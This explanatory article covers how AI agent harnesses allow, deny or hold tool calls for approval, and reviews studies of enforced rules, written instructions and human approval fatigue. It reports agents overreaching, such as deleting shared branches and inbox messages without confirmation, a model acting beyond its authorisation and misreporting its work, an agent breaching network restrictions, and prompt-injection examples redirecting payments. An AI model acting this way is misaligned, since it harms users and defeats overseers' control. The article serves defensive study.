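# Telling AI agents to stop, refuse or ask: permission controls and explained feedback

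## How an agent's action is allowed, refused or held for approval

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions on a user's behalf, such as editing files, running commands or sending email. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, and OpenAI's Codex are two such agents for programmers. A wrong action can destroy work or leak private data, so the makers of agents add a check after the model proposes an action and before the program carries it out. The check can allow the action, refuse it, or hold it until a person decides. A refusal can be a plain "no" or include a reason and an instruction about what to do instead.

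These options differ in how predictable they make the agent, how much work they leave to the user, and how often the agent finishes the job. Most differences come from when a message arrives in the agent's working cycle and who or what reads it.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own can only produce text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request for an action outside the conversation, such as deleting a file. A second program, the harness, carries out the request. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* defines the harness as the layer around the model that provides the tools and manages the model's input. Claude Code is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it.

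The user types a request, and the harness sends it to the model with a description of the available tools. The model replies with text, tool calls, or both. The harness runs any calls and adds their results to the conversation, and the model replies again. This loop repeats until the model replies without a tool call. In Anthropic's example, the user asks the model to fix some failing tests. The model has the harness run the tests, and three fail. It then reads two files, edits one of them, has the tests run again, and reports that they pass. Larger jobs can take dozens of calls.

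Before a call runs, it has to get past the permission gate, the point in the harness where the decision falls. In Anthropic's harness the gate is a fixed sequence of checks, which Anthropic sets out in order:

1. Hooks, which are handlers the user has set up to inspect calls, can deny a call or pass it on.
2. Deny rules block any call that matches them.
3. Ask rules send a matching call to a person.
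4. The permission mode, a general setting for the session, approves some kinds of call and passes on others.
5. Allow rules approve matching calls.
6. Whatever is still undecided goes to a person, or to code that answers for one.

Because of this order, a matching deny rule blocks the call even when the user has switched the session to the mode that skips approval prompts.

Every tool call carries an identifier, and the harness has to return a result with the same identifier even when the call is blocked. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a result format with content, usually text, and an optional error flag. The format has no separate field for a refusal, so the harness puts the refusal where the tool's output would have gone. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

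A denial therefore stops the action, however it is worded, and gives the model text from which to work out its next step. The wording can greatly affect what the agent does afterwards.

### One request, four decisions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident, adapted from the company's internal log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work in Git, the program most software teams use to track versions of their code. Some exist only on one programmer's machine, and others are on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The request was vague, the deletion was destructive, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. This is an example of overreach, which means an action that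 goes beyond what the user's request authorised.

In Anthropic's format the proposed deletion would look roughly like this, with invented branch names:

```
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01",
  "name": "Bash",
  "input": {
    "command": "git push origin --delete login-page typo-fix release-2.3"
  }
}
```

"Bash" is the tool that runs typed commands, and "origin" is Git's usual name for the shared server. The gate can handle this call in four ways. The messages below are also invented, but real ones have the same form.

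| Decision | On the server | What the model reads next |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Three branches disappear | Git's output, listing the deleted branches |
| Bare denial | Nothing changes | "Tool call denied." |
| Explained denial | Nothing changes | "Denied: these branches are on the shared server and the user may have meant only local ones. Delete merged local branches, or ask which server branches should go." |
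| Ask | Nothing changes until a person answers | Nothing during the wait, then the result of whichever answer the person gives |

After the bare denial, the model has to guess whether the command was wrong, one of the three branches was off limits, or nobody may touch the server at all. Depending on the reason, it could sensibly retry, delete the branches one at a time or switch to local branches, but only the last suits this denial. The explained denial removes the guesswork by giving the reason and adding a directive, which tells the agent what to do next. Reasons seem to help, since agents in *LEANGUARD* (2026), a test of guardrails for tool-using agents, recovered from denials more often when they received feedback.

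When an action needs approval, the agent's loop pauses. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how this works in the company's toolkit for building agents. Instead of executing the tool, the run records an interruption and gives the application a list of pending decisions and a saved state. After a person approves or rejects the pending actions, the run resumes from where it stopped. The application can store the saved state and resume the run much later. In Claude Code's auto mode, now the starting mode for terminal sessions, a second model reviews most of the calls that a person would otherwise have to review.

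A person who is asked to approve an action can do more than say yes or no. Anthropic lists approving the call unchanged, approving it with changes, approving it and remembering the decision, rejecting it with a reason, suggesting an alternative, and sending a new instruction. By approving with changes, the user could remove release-2.3 from the command and let the agent delete only the other two branches.

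Small differences in how a harness handles these answers can matter more than the answers themselves. In Claude Code, Anthropic explains, a comment attached to "No" goes to the model as the reason for the denial, and work continues. A "No" without a comment, in the main conversation, stops the turn. A comment attached to "Yes" reaches the model only after the action has run, so if a user approves the deletion with the note "but keep release-2.3", release-2.3 is deleted before the model sees the note. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, when a user rejects an action without a message, OpenAI's toolkit supplies a default one, which the model receives when the application resumes the run, so the agent looks for another way instead of stopping.

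### Four channels

There are four places where a user can tell an agent not to delete something, and the approval prompt is one of them. People who set up agents easily confuse the four because the same sentence can be given in several of them.

The harness applies permission rules, which Anthropic describes as "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". If the user has denied commands that begin with "git push", the harness blocks the deletion above, however the model interpreted the request. A rule that denies a whole tool by name takes effect earlier. It removes the tool from what the model sees, so the model does not propose the call and receives no denial.

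A written instruction, such as "confirm before deleting anything", affects what the model tries to do but does not change what the harness permits. The user can type it into the conversation or keep it in a project file that the harness loads. When a conversation grows too long for the model to process, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. It recommends putting lasting instructions in the project file, which the harness supplies again with every request.

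An answer to an approval prompt applies to one proposed call and comes before that call runs. The developer and teacher Matt Pocock, in *Permission request*, treats a denial with a message as a chance to steer the model, since it arrives just as the model is deciding its next step. But the user can only answer when the harness shows a prompt. If an allow rule already covers "git push", no prompt about release-2.3 will appear.

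Finally, the user can send a message while the agent is working. In Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels the running tool call, and the agent waits for a new instruction. If the user types a correction without pressing Escape, the model reads it after any running tool calls finish, according to Anthropic's guide. This is usually soon enough for file edits, because Claude Code takes a snapshot before each edit and the user can restore it. The snapshots do not cover remote systems. If the agent is deleting three remote branches, a correction typed during the deletion reaches the model after the branches are gone.

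### Three yardsticks

Predictability means that the same call in the same circumstances gets the same decision, which anyone can test by submitting it repeatedly. It also means that the decision matches what the user expected, which can be tested only by finding out what that was. A system can pass one test and fail the other. For example, Claude Code checks deny rules before allow rules, however specific the allow rule is, so a user who denies every "git push" and then allows pushes to one harmless branch will be surprised to find that those pushes are still denied every time.

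More dangerously, an agent may also act without asking when the user expects to be asked. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Anthropic's Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the call as needing no approval. The researchers could observe the product only from outside, and it may have changed since.

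User effort is easier to count: the number of approval prompts, the seconds spent on them, the words typed in reply, and the time spent writing rules beforehand. Leaving out the time spent writing rules makes any system that moves work from the run to the set-up appear to need less effort than it does. Waiting time should be counted separately, because a prompt left unanswered during a meeting takes no effort from the user but delays the job until the meeting ends.

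Having few prompts is not always good, because a user can stop them by making a standing rule, a decision in advance for a whole category of actions, and the category may be wider than the user realises. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) had 16 people work through nine tasks with a permission system called ConLeash and with a simpler one. "Always Allow" granted unrestricted use of the tool in the simpler system, but in ConLeash it applied only within a specific boundary.

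Measuring task reliability takes several metrics, because any single one is easy to game. A gate that denies every call has a block rate, the share of unauthorised actions stopped, of 100 percent. It also never interrupts the user and is perfectly consistent, but it prevents the agent from doing its task, such as deleting old branches. On a test made up only of harmful actions, this useless gate would rank above any gate that lets work through.

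The remedy is to score a gate on both the actions it should allow and those it should stop. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) does this with a simulated agent that goes beyond the user's request. It compares how many required actions the agent completes, how much overreach the gate stops, how many prompts appear, and how much time the user spends intervening. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), a study of systems in which several agents work together, links prohibited uses to required ones in its tests. In the branch example, such a pair might be deleting release-2.3 on the server, which must fail, and deleting a merged local branch, which must succeed. If a pair counts only when both results are correct, a gate that denies everything or allows everything scores zero.

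A gate that wrongly blocks only a few calls causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a gate blocks one in a hundred legitimate calls at random, and a job takes 70 calls. About half of all jobs will hit at least one wrong block. If a block ends the run, those jobs fail. If the agent instead receives the denial as text and finds another permitted way to proceed, the job only takes an extra step. Anthropic gives this reason for letting its agent continue after a denial.

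The last number is recovery, meaning that the agent reaches a permitted result after a denial. Researchers do not all count it the same way, so the rates from *MetaPermit* and *LEANGUARD* cannot be compared. *MetaPermit* (2026), which tests an access-control system for agents, reports how often the agent still completed the user's task in cases where a denial occurred. It separately counts cases with repeated denials and the tool calls attempted after the first one. *LEANGUARD* reports recoveries as a share of denied actions, and describes agents that meet the missing requirement, for instance by obtaining confirmation, and then repeat the call. An agent that gave up on the server and tidied the local branches instead could count as recovered by *MetaPermit*'s measure, if that was what the user wanted, without repeating the denied call. *LEANGUARD*'s total also includes denied actions whose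 missing requirement the agent had no way to meet, which lowers its percentage.

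## Enforced rules and written instructions: which makes an agent predictable

An enforced rule is usually more predictable than a written instruction. The harness runs the rule as ordinary code, which gives the same answer to the same input, whereas a model may follow an instruction in its prompt a hundred times and then skip it. But the rule's answer can still vary if the facts it receives vary, and in several newer systems a language model supplies those facts.

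### How a rule reaches a decision

When a call arrives, the harness has to find the rules that apply, settle any conflict between them, and use a default if none apply. Any of these steps can surprise the user.

A harness can find which rules apply to a call simply by comparing text, as with the earlier rule against commands beginning with "git push". That rule would miss a script called cleanup.sh that contains the same command, because the text the harness receives doesn't begin with "git push". Other systems match on what a call does, such as "deletes something" or "spends money". These rules still apply when the wording changes, but a person or a program has to decide which calls belong in each category.

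Rules can conflict when one tool call falls under several of them. Suppose a user allows the agent to send email but wants it to ask before spending money, and the agent calls a tool that buys a ticket and emails the receipt. One solution is to apply the most restrictive rule, here "ask". Ting Yan's proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, works this way in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The order of the rules then doesn't matter, but the user cannot make an exception to a ban, which is also true of Claude Code's deny rules.

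The alternative is an ordered list in which the first matching rule applies. A user can make an exception by putting "allow pushes to the branch scratch" above "deny all pushes". If the order is reversed, the exception never takes effect, and the user may not find out until a push fails.

By default, *MetaPermit* and *LEANGUARD* deny any call that no rule allows. This is safe and consistent, but any tool the rule-writer forgot about stops working. Yan's proxy asks the user instead, which keeps such tools usable and makes the outcome depend on the user's answer. Users may prefer this, since most of the rules people wrote in Yan's user study were "ask" rules.

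### LEANGUARD's condition for allowing a call

LEANGUARD's developers wrote their guard in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs about its own programs. A policy contains three kinds of rule. A permit puts an action in an authorised class, a requirement adds a condition that must also hold, and a forbid blocks an action outright. The guard allows a call if at least one permit holds, every requirement that applies is met, no forbid applies, and none of the checks ran into an error. In symbols, where c stands for the proposed call together with the relevant facts and the history so far:

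```
allow(c)  ⇔  (p1(c) ∨ p2(c) ∨ ...)        at least one permit holds
           ∧ (r1(c) ∧ r2(c) ∧ ...)        every requirement holds
           ∧ (¬f1(c) ∧ ¬f2(c) ∧ ...)      no forbid holds
           ∧ ErrorFree(c)                 no check failed to run
```

The symbol ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". If the policy contains no permit for a call, the first line is false and the guard denies the call, so the formula makes denial the default. Restrictions also override permissions, since no permit, however broad, can make up for an unmet requirement.

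A shop's customer-service agent might try to exchange an item and charge the price difference to a gift card because of an instruction planted in a tool output. The permit holds, since exchanges are part of the agent's job. But the guard denies the call because one requirement is that the customer has confirmed this exact exchange, and they haven't. It would deny the call even if the planted text included a claim that the customer had agreed, because it takes its facts only from the shop's database and its own record of events, and does not count text in tool outputs as evidence.

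Under the last line of the formula, LEANGUARD treats a missing database reply as an error and denies the call. For example, a requirement might say that the order must not have an earlier refund. If the database failed to reply, a carelessly written program would take that to mean there was no refund and let the call through.

The developers tested the guard on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. The benchmark gives the agent the company's policy in writing, so runs without the guard show how well written instructions work alone. Over 1,390 such episodes with five fairly small Qwen models, agents carried out at least 33 calls that changed the company's records and that the formal rules forbid. With the guard they carried out none, a result guaranteed by its design, since it runs only the calls it has allowed.

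Without guards, the agent made the 33 calls in 28 episodes, so the written policy failed in about 2% of unguarded episodes in a way that a rule could have caught. The true figure is probably higher, because the developers could not check afterwards whether the customer had consented. In 17 of the 33 calls, the agent had skipped a required earlier step, such as identifying the customer. In 14, the record was in the wrong state for the action, and only 3 broke an outright prohibition (one call fits two categories).

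Enforcement reduced task completion from 72.7% without the guard to 68.9% when denials came without feedback. Nearly all of that drop came from the retail jobs. When denials came with feedback, the drop was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

### One call through MetaPermit's list

A shop's database can show who owns an order, but MetaPermit has to settle questions a database can't answer, such as whether a payment is what the user had in mind. A model fills in a short form about each proposed call, and MetaPermit runs the answers through a fixed list of rules.

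The form has five questions. Does the user want an action or only a conversation? Is the goal clear, ambiguous or incomprehensible? Is the risk high or low? Does the tool serve the goal directly, prepare for it, merely help with it, or have nothing to do with it? Do the details of the tool call fit the request?

In the worked example, a user asks the agent to look through recent transactions and send a friend the excess from a shared dinner, and gives the friend's account number. A planted instruction tells the agent to send a small sum to a different account. Both payments use the same tool, and the model's answers differ only on the last question, because the details of the planted transfer do not fit the user's request.

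| Rule, in order | Verdict | Planted transfer | Genuine refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: the user wants no action | Deny | No match | No match |
| R2: the goal is incomprehensible | Deny | No match | No match |
| R3: the tool has nothing to do with the goal | Deny | No match | No match |
| R4: the details do not fit the request | Deny | **Denied here** | No match |
| R5: the goal is ambiguous and the risk high | Deny | | No match |
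| R6: the tool merely helps and the risk is high | Deny | | No match |
| R7: the risk is low | Allow | | No match |
| R8: the goal is clear and the tool necessary | Allow | | **Allowed here** |
| Anything else | Deny | | |

The five questions have 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 96 possible sets of answers, and 8 of them lead to "allow". A reader can see everything this policy permits by reading those eight, which isn't possible with a paragraph of instructions in a prompt.

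But the list applies only after the model has labelled the request. If the model marks the same refund request as "ambiguous" on one run and "clear" on the next, R5 denies the refund the first time and R8 allows it the second, even though the rules haven't changed.

### When the facts going in are wrong

*MetaPermit* tested how consistent verdicts are by running each of 50 proposed calls through its system 20 times with identical inputs. It did the same with a model that judged each call directly and answered only "permit" or "deny". The system gave the same verdict all 20 times for 42% of the calls, compared with 32% for the direct judge. The paper's headline claim of "31% more consistent authorization decisions" is the relative increase from 32% to 42%.

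The arithmetic is correct, but the difference is only ten percentage points, or five calls out of 50, on a single model. Even with that difference, the verdict changed at least once for 58% of the calls. Most verdicts changed only occasionally, since on average 90% of the runs for a call agreed with its most common verdict, compared with 87% for the direct judge. The developers left the model's randomness setting at the provider's default, so a lower setting might have made both systems more consistent.

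The fixed rules offset some of the variation in the answers. The completed form was identical in all 20 runs for only 3 of the 50 calls, but for another 18, the rules gave the same verdict every time even though the answers varied. This is an advantage over asking a model for a yes or no, though a much smaller one than a buyer might expect from the phrase "deterministic policy".

MetaPermit looks better against deliberate attacks. The developers gave it 95 malicious calls, with text that gave the model the exact answers needed for approval. The text changed the model's answer about risk in about one call in six. None of the 95 was approved, because the model still marked the details of every call as not fitting the request.

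Yan examined a simpler task, in which a model assigns each tool to categories once, before the agent uses it. The model read the tool's name, description and list of accepted inputs, then labelled what the tool could do, for example delete, send or spend. Yan checked the model's labels against those of three people who had independently labelled the same 120 tools. On the 100 tools not used to refine the model's instructions, its full set of labels matched the human set 69% of the time, and its main label was right 90% of the time.

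Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each category of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped, and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. At these rates, if an agent had 200 tools and 20 of them could delete things, a rule against deleting would leave about three of the 20 working and disable about seven tools that can't delete anything. The error rates would probably be lower for a real user's tools, because Yan deliberately filled the test set with ambiguous and high-stakes ones.

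Asking the user about doubtful cases helped only slightly. When the proxy asked whenever the model's stated confidence was low, the share of dangerous tools that could run without review fell from 14% to 11%, but the share of harmless tools that triggered a needless block or prompt rose from 4% to 7%. The benefit was small because only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold, and the model made most of its mistakes on tools above it.

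The labels were also inconsistent. Yan had the model label ten difficult tools and ten clear ones, ten times each. The clear tools got the same labels every time, but five of the difficult ones got different action labels on different runs. The proxy stores the first set of labels and reuses them, so this variation doesn't show in normal use. That makes decisions repeatable, but a tool that is mislabelled at first stays mislabelled. Yan concluded that the labeller was not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own, even without testing any tool whose maker had written a misleading description.

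Some tools, such as a general command shell, do not fit a category because they can read a file, delete it or email it to a stranger, depending on what the agent types. In its tests on DTap, a collection of attacks on agents mixed with ordinary tasks, LEANGUARD stopped 5,792 calls because it could not determine what they would do. Almost half were general shell commands.

People also make mistakes when they turn a policy into code. Two of LEANGUARD's customer-service rules were stricter than the agent's written policy. One of them limited how often the agent could modify a retail order. Of the 1,702 calls the guard stopped, it stopped 164 only because of these two rules. The guard's proofs guarantee that the program applies the rules as written, but they cannot show that the rules are right.

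### The same rules in the prompt

*How Steering Hooks Achieved 100% Agent Accuracy Where Prompts and Workflows Failed* offers the most direct comparison between enforced checks and written instructions. The article, published by Strands Agents, promotes a feature of the Strands Agents toolkit from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The author built the agents, chose the scenarios and scored the results, so the figures are best treated as a vendor's demonstration.

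The agent in the test renews library books. It must check that a book is not on recall, look up the user's card number, renew for no more than 30 days, send a confirmation and sound encouraging throughout. The author built five versions and ran each one 100 times in each of six scenarios, for 600 runs per version and 3,000 in all.

| How the agent got its rules | Runs passed | Weakest scenario | Average input tokens |
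|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 15.7% | 0% in five of the six | 1,870 |
| Short instructions in the prompt | 82.5% | 57%, user gives a wrong card number | 2,329 |
| Detailed written procedure | 99.8% | 99%, user gives a wrong card number | 9,879 |
| Checks with feedback | 100% | None | 3,346 |
| Fixed workflow | 80.8% | 2%, user asks which books they have | 3,116 |

Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and its provider charges for. The "checks with feedback" are mostly short pieces of code that run just before a tool call. If the agent tries to renew a book without looking up its status, the code cancels the call and sends the model a message to check the status and try again. A second model checks the agent's tone, and a separate gateway enforces the 30-day limit.

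The title contrasts the checks with "prompts", and the 17.5-point gap between the checks and the short instructions is large. But the detailed procedure is also a written instruction, and it failed once in 600 runs. This evidence doesn't show that the checks were more reliable than a careful written procedure, since even a perfect score over 600 independent runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.5%. The checks did clearly reduce the amount of text, as the written procedure needed about three times as many input tokens.

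The checks also tested several of the things that were scored, such as whether the agent had looked up the book's status and used the right card, so a high score on those points was almost guaranteed.

With the short instructions, the agent never broke the 30-day limit when a user asked for a 90-day renewal, because the limit is a single number that applies at an obvious moment. The agent failed when it had to remember a step that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. In 43% of the failed runs it renewed the book without checking its status, and in 40% it forgot the confirmation. This agrees with the τ²-bench result, where skipped steps were the largest group of forbidden calls. Rules of the form "do this before that" seem to need enforcement most, and they are easy to enforce because the harness already records every call.

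Yan cites an incident in which an agent deleted messages from a researcher's inbox despite the written instruction "confirm before acting".

### What the rules leave out

In the library test, the agent with a fixed workflow had only rules to follow. The workflow laid out the renewal process as a chart of steps, and the agent passed 96.6% of runs on the five scenarios that fit the chart. In another scenario, a user asked which books they had checked out, a question the chart didn't cover. The agent failed 98 of 100 runs, while the agent with no rules passed 94.

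The best argument for written instructions is that a model can apply "be careful with other people's files" to a situation the writer never imagined. A rule can only match what its author described, so rules written in advance tend to fail when something new comes up. The new action is permitted if the default is to allow, and blocked if the default is to deny, even when the user plainly wants it done.

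Denying permissions can prevent an agent from doing much of its ordinary work. *LEANGUARD*'s rules for DTap let the agent read records but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agent's success at ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because so many of those tasks involve changing something. Equally strict rules suited the work in telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely involve changes. Success at those tasks stayed at 75%, while the success rate of attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

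MetaPermit shows a milder form of the same effect. With the model MiniMax-M2.7, it barely reduced task completion on four fairly standard sets of tasks under attack, from 72.0% to 69.4%. On three open-ended sets, completion fell by 15 to 25 percentage points. Those tasks are longer and sometimes require the agent to act on useful instructions from third parties. A rule that the details of a call must fit the user's request may well handle such instructions poorly, though the developers did not isolate the cause.

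Much of an agent's behaviour also never passes through the permission gate. An agent that gives a customer false information about a policy has made no tool call, so the gate has nothing to block. In customer-service and travel attacks where the harm lay in the reply itself, 30.2% still succeeded with LEANGUARD switched on, compared with 41.0% without it. The options for controlling the tone of a message or the honesty of a report are a written instruction and a second model that reads the output.

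Enforced rules and written instructions make different things predictable, so an agent with only one of them will be unreliable in ways the other would have fixed. A deny rule reliably blocks a particular action, provided the harness recognises it. A good written procedure makes the agent more likely to do the job properly, including the parts no rule covers.

### Will better models make rules unnecessary?

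Someone could accept all of this and still see permission rules as a temporary aid for the models of 2026. Most of the failures above involve a model skipping a step or ignoring a limit, and better models might stop doing that.

OpenAI published some evidence for this view when it launched its flagship model in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

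The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. On 28 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI said it had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", as quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests it also failed to report accurately what it had done. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it scored worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not name.

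Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the model as better at complex tasks and less prone to stopping before the job is finished, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". But it would also carry on without asking the user's permission, and sometimes use outside tools when that was unsafe. Jain told the Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

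That difficulty seems to me the heart of the matter.

 

Training a model to get past obstacles may also teach it to get past missing permissions, since a missing permission is an obstacle too. This is a guess, because OpenAI had not established the cause when it shelved the model. If it is right, a model that gets better at finishing tasks will not automatically get better at staying within limits, and may sometimes get worse at it.

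GPT-6 Astra's own record is also worse than the zero indicates. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulated attacks run by the UK's AI Security Institute with OpenAI's standard safeguards off, the model sometimes continued after reading that its target was out of scope.

A deny rule for "git push" gives the same decision whichever model proposes the command. Someone who relies on a written instruction has to check with each new model that it still works, and the 6.1 case shows that an instruction can work less well in a newer version. This doesn't rule out models becoming trustworthy enough. OpenAI caught the problem before release, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

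Enforcement can also fail. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September because an agent had got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, Digital Trends reports. OpenAI responded with a stricter restriction, resuming training only after it had cut off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

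## Asking a person to approve: attention, effort and errors

An ask rule protects the user only if the person who receives the prompt reads it, understands it and is willing to say no. Research from 2026 suggests that many people stop reading prompts once they become frequent, and that people who do read them often approve things they never asked for.

### What people do with approval prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of the prompts if 97% of the commands were fine. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

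Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting a job, so they are willing to push back. But inattention can't explain all of the gap between 3% and 39%, because a plan covers a whole job and leaves more to disagree with, and rejecting one is an ordinary way to ask for changes.

Telling inattention from agreement requires planting a command that nobody should approve. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers, paid through a research vendor to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

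Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

With this many testers, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way, but the study's design leaves more room for doubt. Anthropic was studying its own product, and it published the result to justify replacing human approval with automated review as the default. Each tester faced only one planted command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people and doesn't show how any one person's attention changed as they tired. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk. Developers might check commands more carefully when their own database is in danger.

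On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which usually makes people more careful. Even if developers at their own desks refused three times as many of these commands, they would still approve more than half.

Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Of these rules, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. 62% of users had either used the mode that skips prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. The 97% figure leaves out the decisions these users no longer make.

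*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and traced 105 of them partly to problems with the user's review. In 80 reports the user had let the agent run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt hadn't told the user enough to judge the action (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. These counts can't show how risky it is to turn prompts off, because people don't report uneventful sessions. But uninformative prompts can lead users to turn prompts off, since users who get a stream of prompts they can't interpret have good reason to stop looking at them.

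The problem is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier research which found that few people read or understand the permission screens shown when they install an app, and that people habitually accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate. Agents add a new difficulty, because whether an action is harmful may depend on something outside the action itself. For example, emailing a spreadsheet to a supplier is harmless unless the agent pasted customer records into it three steps earlier.

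The person answering an approval prompt is also busy with other work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goal while also checking the agent's accuracy, judging the safety of its steps and foreseeing their possible consequences. For someone concentrating on fixing a bug, the prompt is an interruption.

Researchers call the resulting habit of approving without looking "approval fatigue". In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity name it as a core weakness of approving actions one at a time. The same document cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attackers exploiting this habit by wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

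### How programmers say they decide

The testers' clicks show what they approved but not why. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked programmers directly, interviewing 18 who used agents at work and then surveying 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

Nearly half of those 107 (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully. A third skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. Some checked only which file the request named (31.8%) or looked only at the command or title (25.2%). Respondents could choose several answers, so these groups overlap.

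Their attention depended mostly on the kind of action. About three quarters took more care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% took more care when a request was unexpected. Most (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, but 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrator rights. For deletion, 69.2% were less likely to grant permission and 23.4% would never grant it.

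These rules of thumb are sensible and easy to apply, because a programmer can recognise a deletion at a glance. They work badly on dangerous requests that don't look dangerous. The "python3 setup.py" prompt isn't visibly a deletion or a request for administrator rights, so someone using these rules would probably approve it.

People also pay less attention as requests repeat. A third of respondents admitted becoming less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share is higher. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all alike and stopped caring. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using a fast tool. A third interviewee, who had three hours to deliver some work, described generating the code, testing it and shipping it without reading anything.

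Several interviewees also paid less attention when the agent was working in a closed-off environment where it could do little damage. That is reasonable when attention is limited, and it is another reason to be careful with Anthropic's result. Its testers were working in such an environment, and some may have approved the dangerous command because they assumed it couldn't hurt anything.

Seven in ten respondents said they pay close attention to permissions. That is hard to reconcile with the block rate of 13.6%, though that rate came from a different group of people. The survey relied on volunteers recruited through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, and nobody observed them working. Respondents may well be describing how they treat the requests they remember, which are the alarming ones.

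Judging by the interviews, a click on "allow" is weak evidence of what the user wants. Some systems learn from past approvals and grant similar requests automatically. If the user approved requests without much thought because they were tired or running late, the system will keep granting similar ones.

Users don't always have a better option than frequent prompts. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents and found that the usual alternative was an automated reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission attached, and users could not give that approval in advance.

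### Three permission designs, one simulated day

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan studied people from outside the software industry, who are more likely to use an agent for email, travel and shopping. All 113 participants supervised an agent through the same scripted day of 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying travel insurance, reading the user's bank transactions to help with a budget, or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

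One group of participants had to allow or deny every action. For a second group, a model had already reviewed the actions. It let 8 run and escalated 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach. A third group began by setting standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

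| | Approve every action | Automated review with escalation | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with standing rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), which means it let through about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person. It also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups allowed nearly all the required actions, so nobody got a high block rate by refusing everything.

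Standing rules cut the number of prompts by about 40%, but they didn't reliably save time. Each person in that group spent about 98 seconds answering prompts, which leaves roughly 31 seconds for writing the four rules. Someone who kept the same rules for a second day wouldn't need to spend those 31 seconds again. Yan expects the benefit to grow with use, but the study covered only one day.

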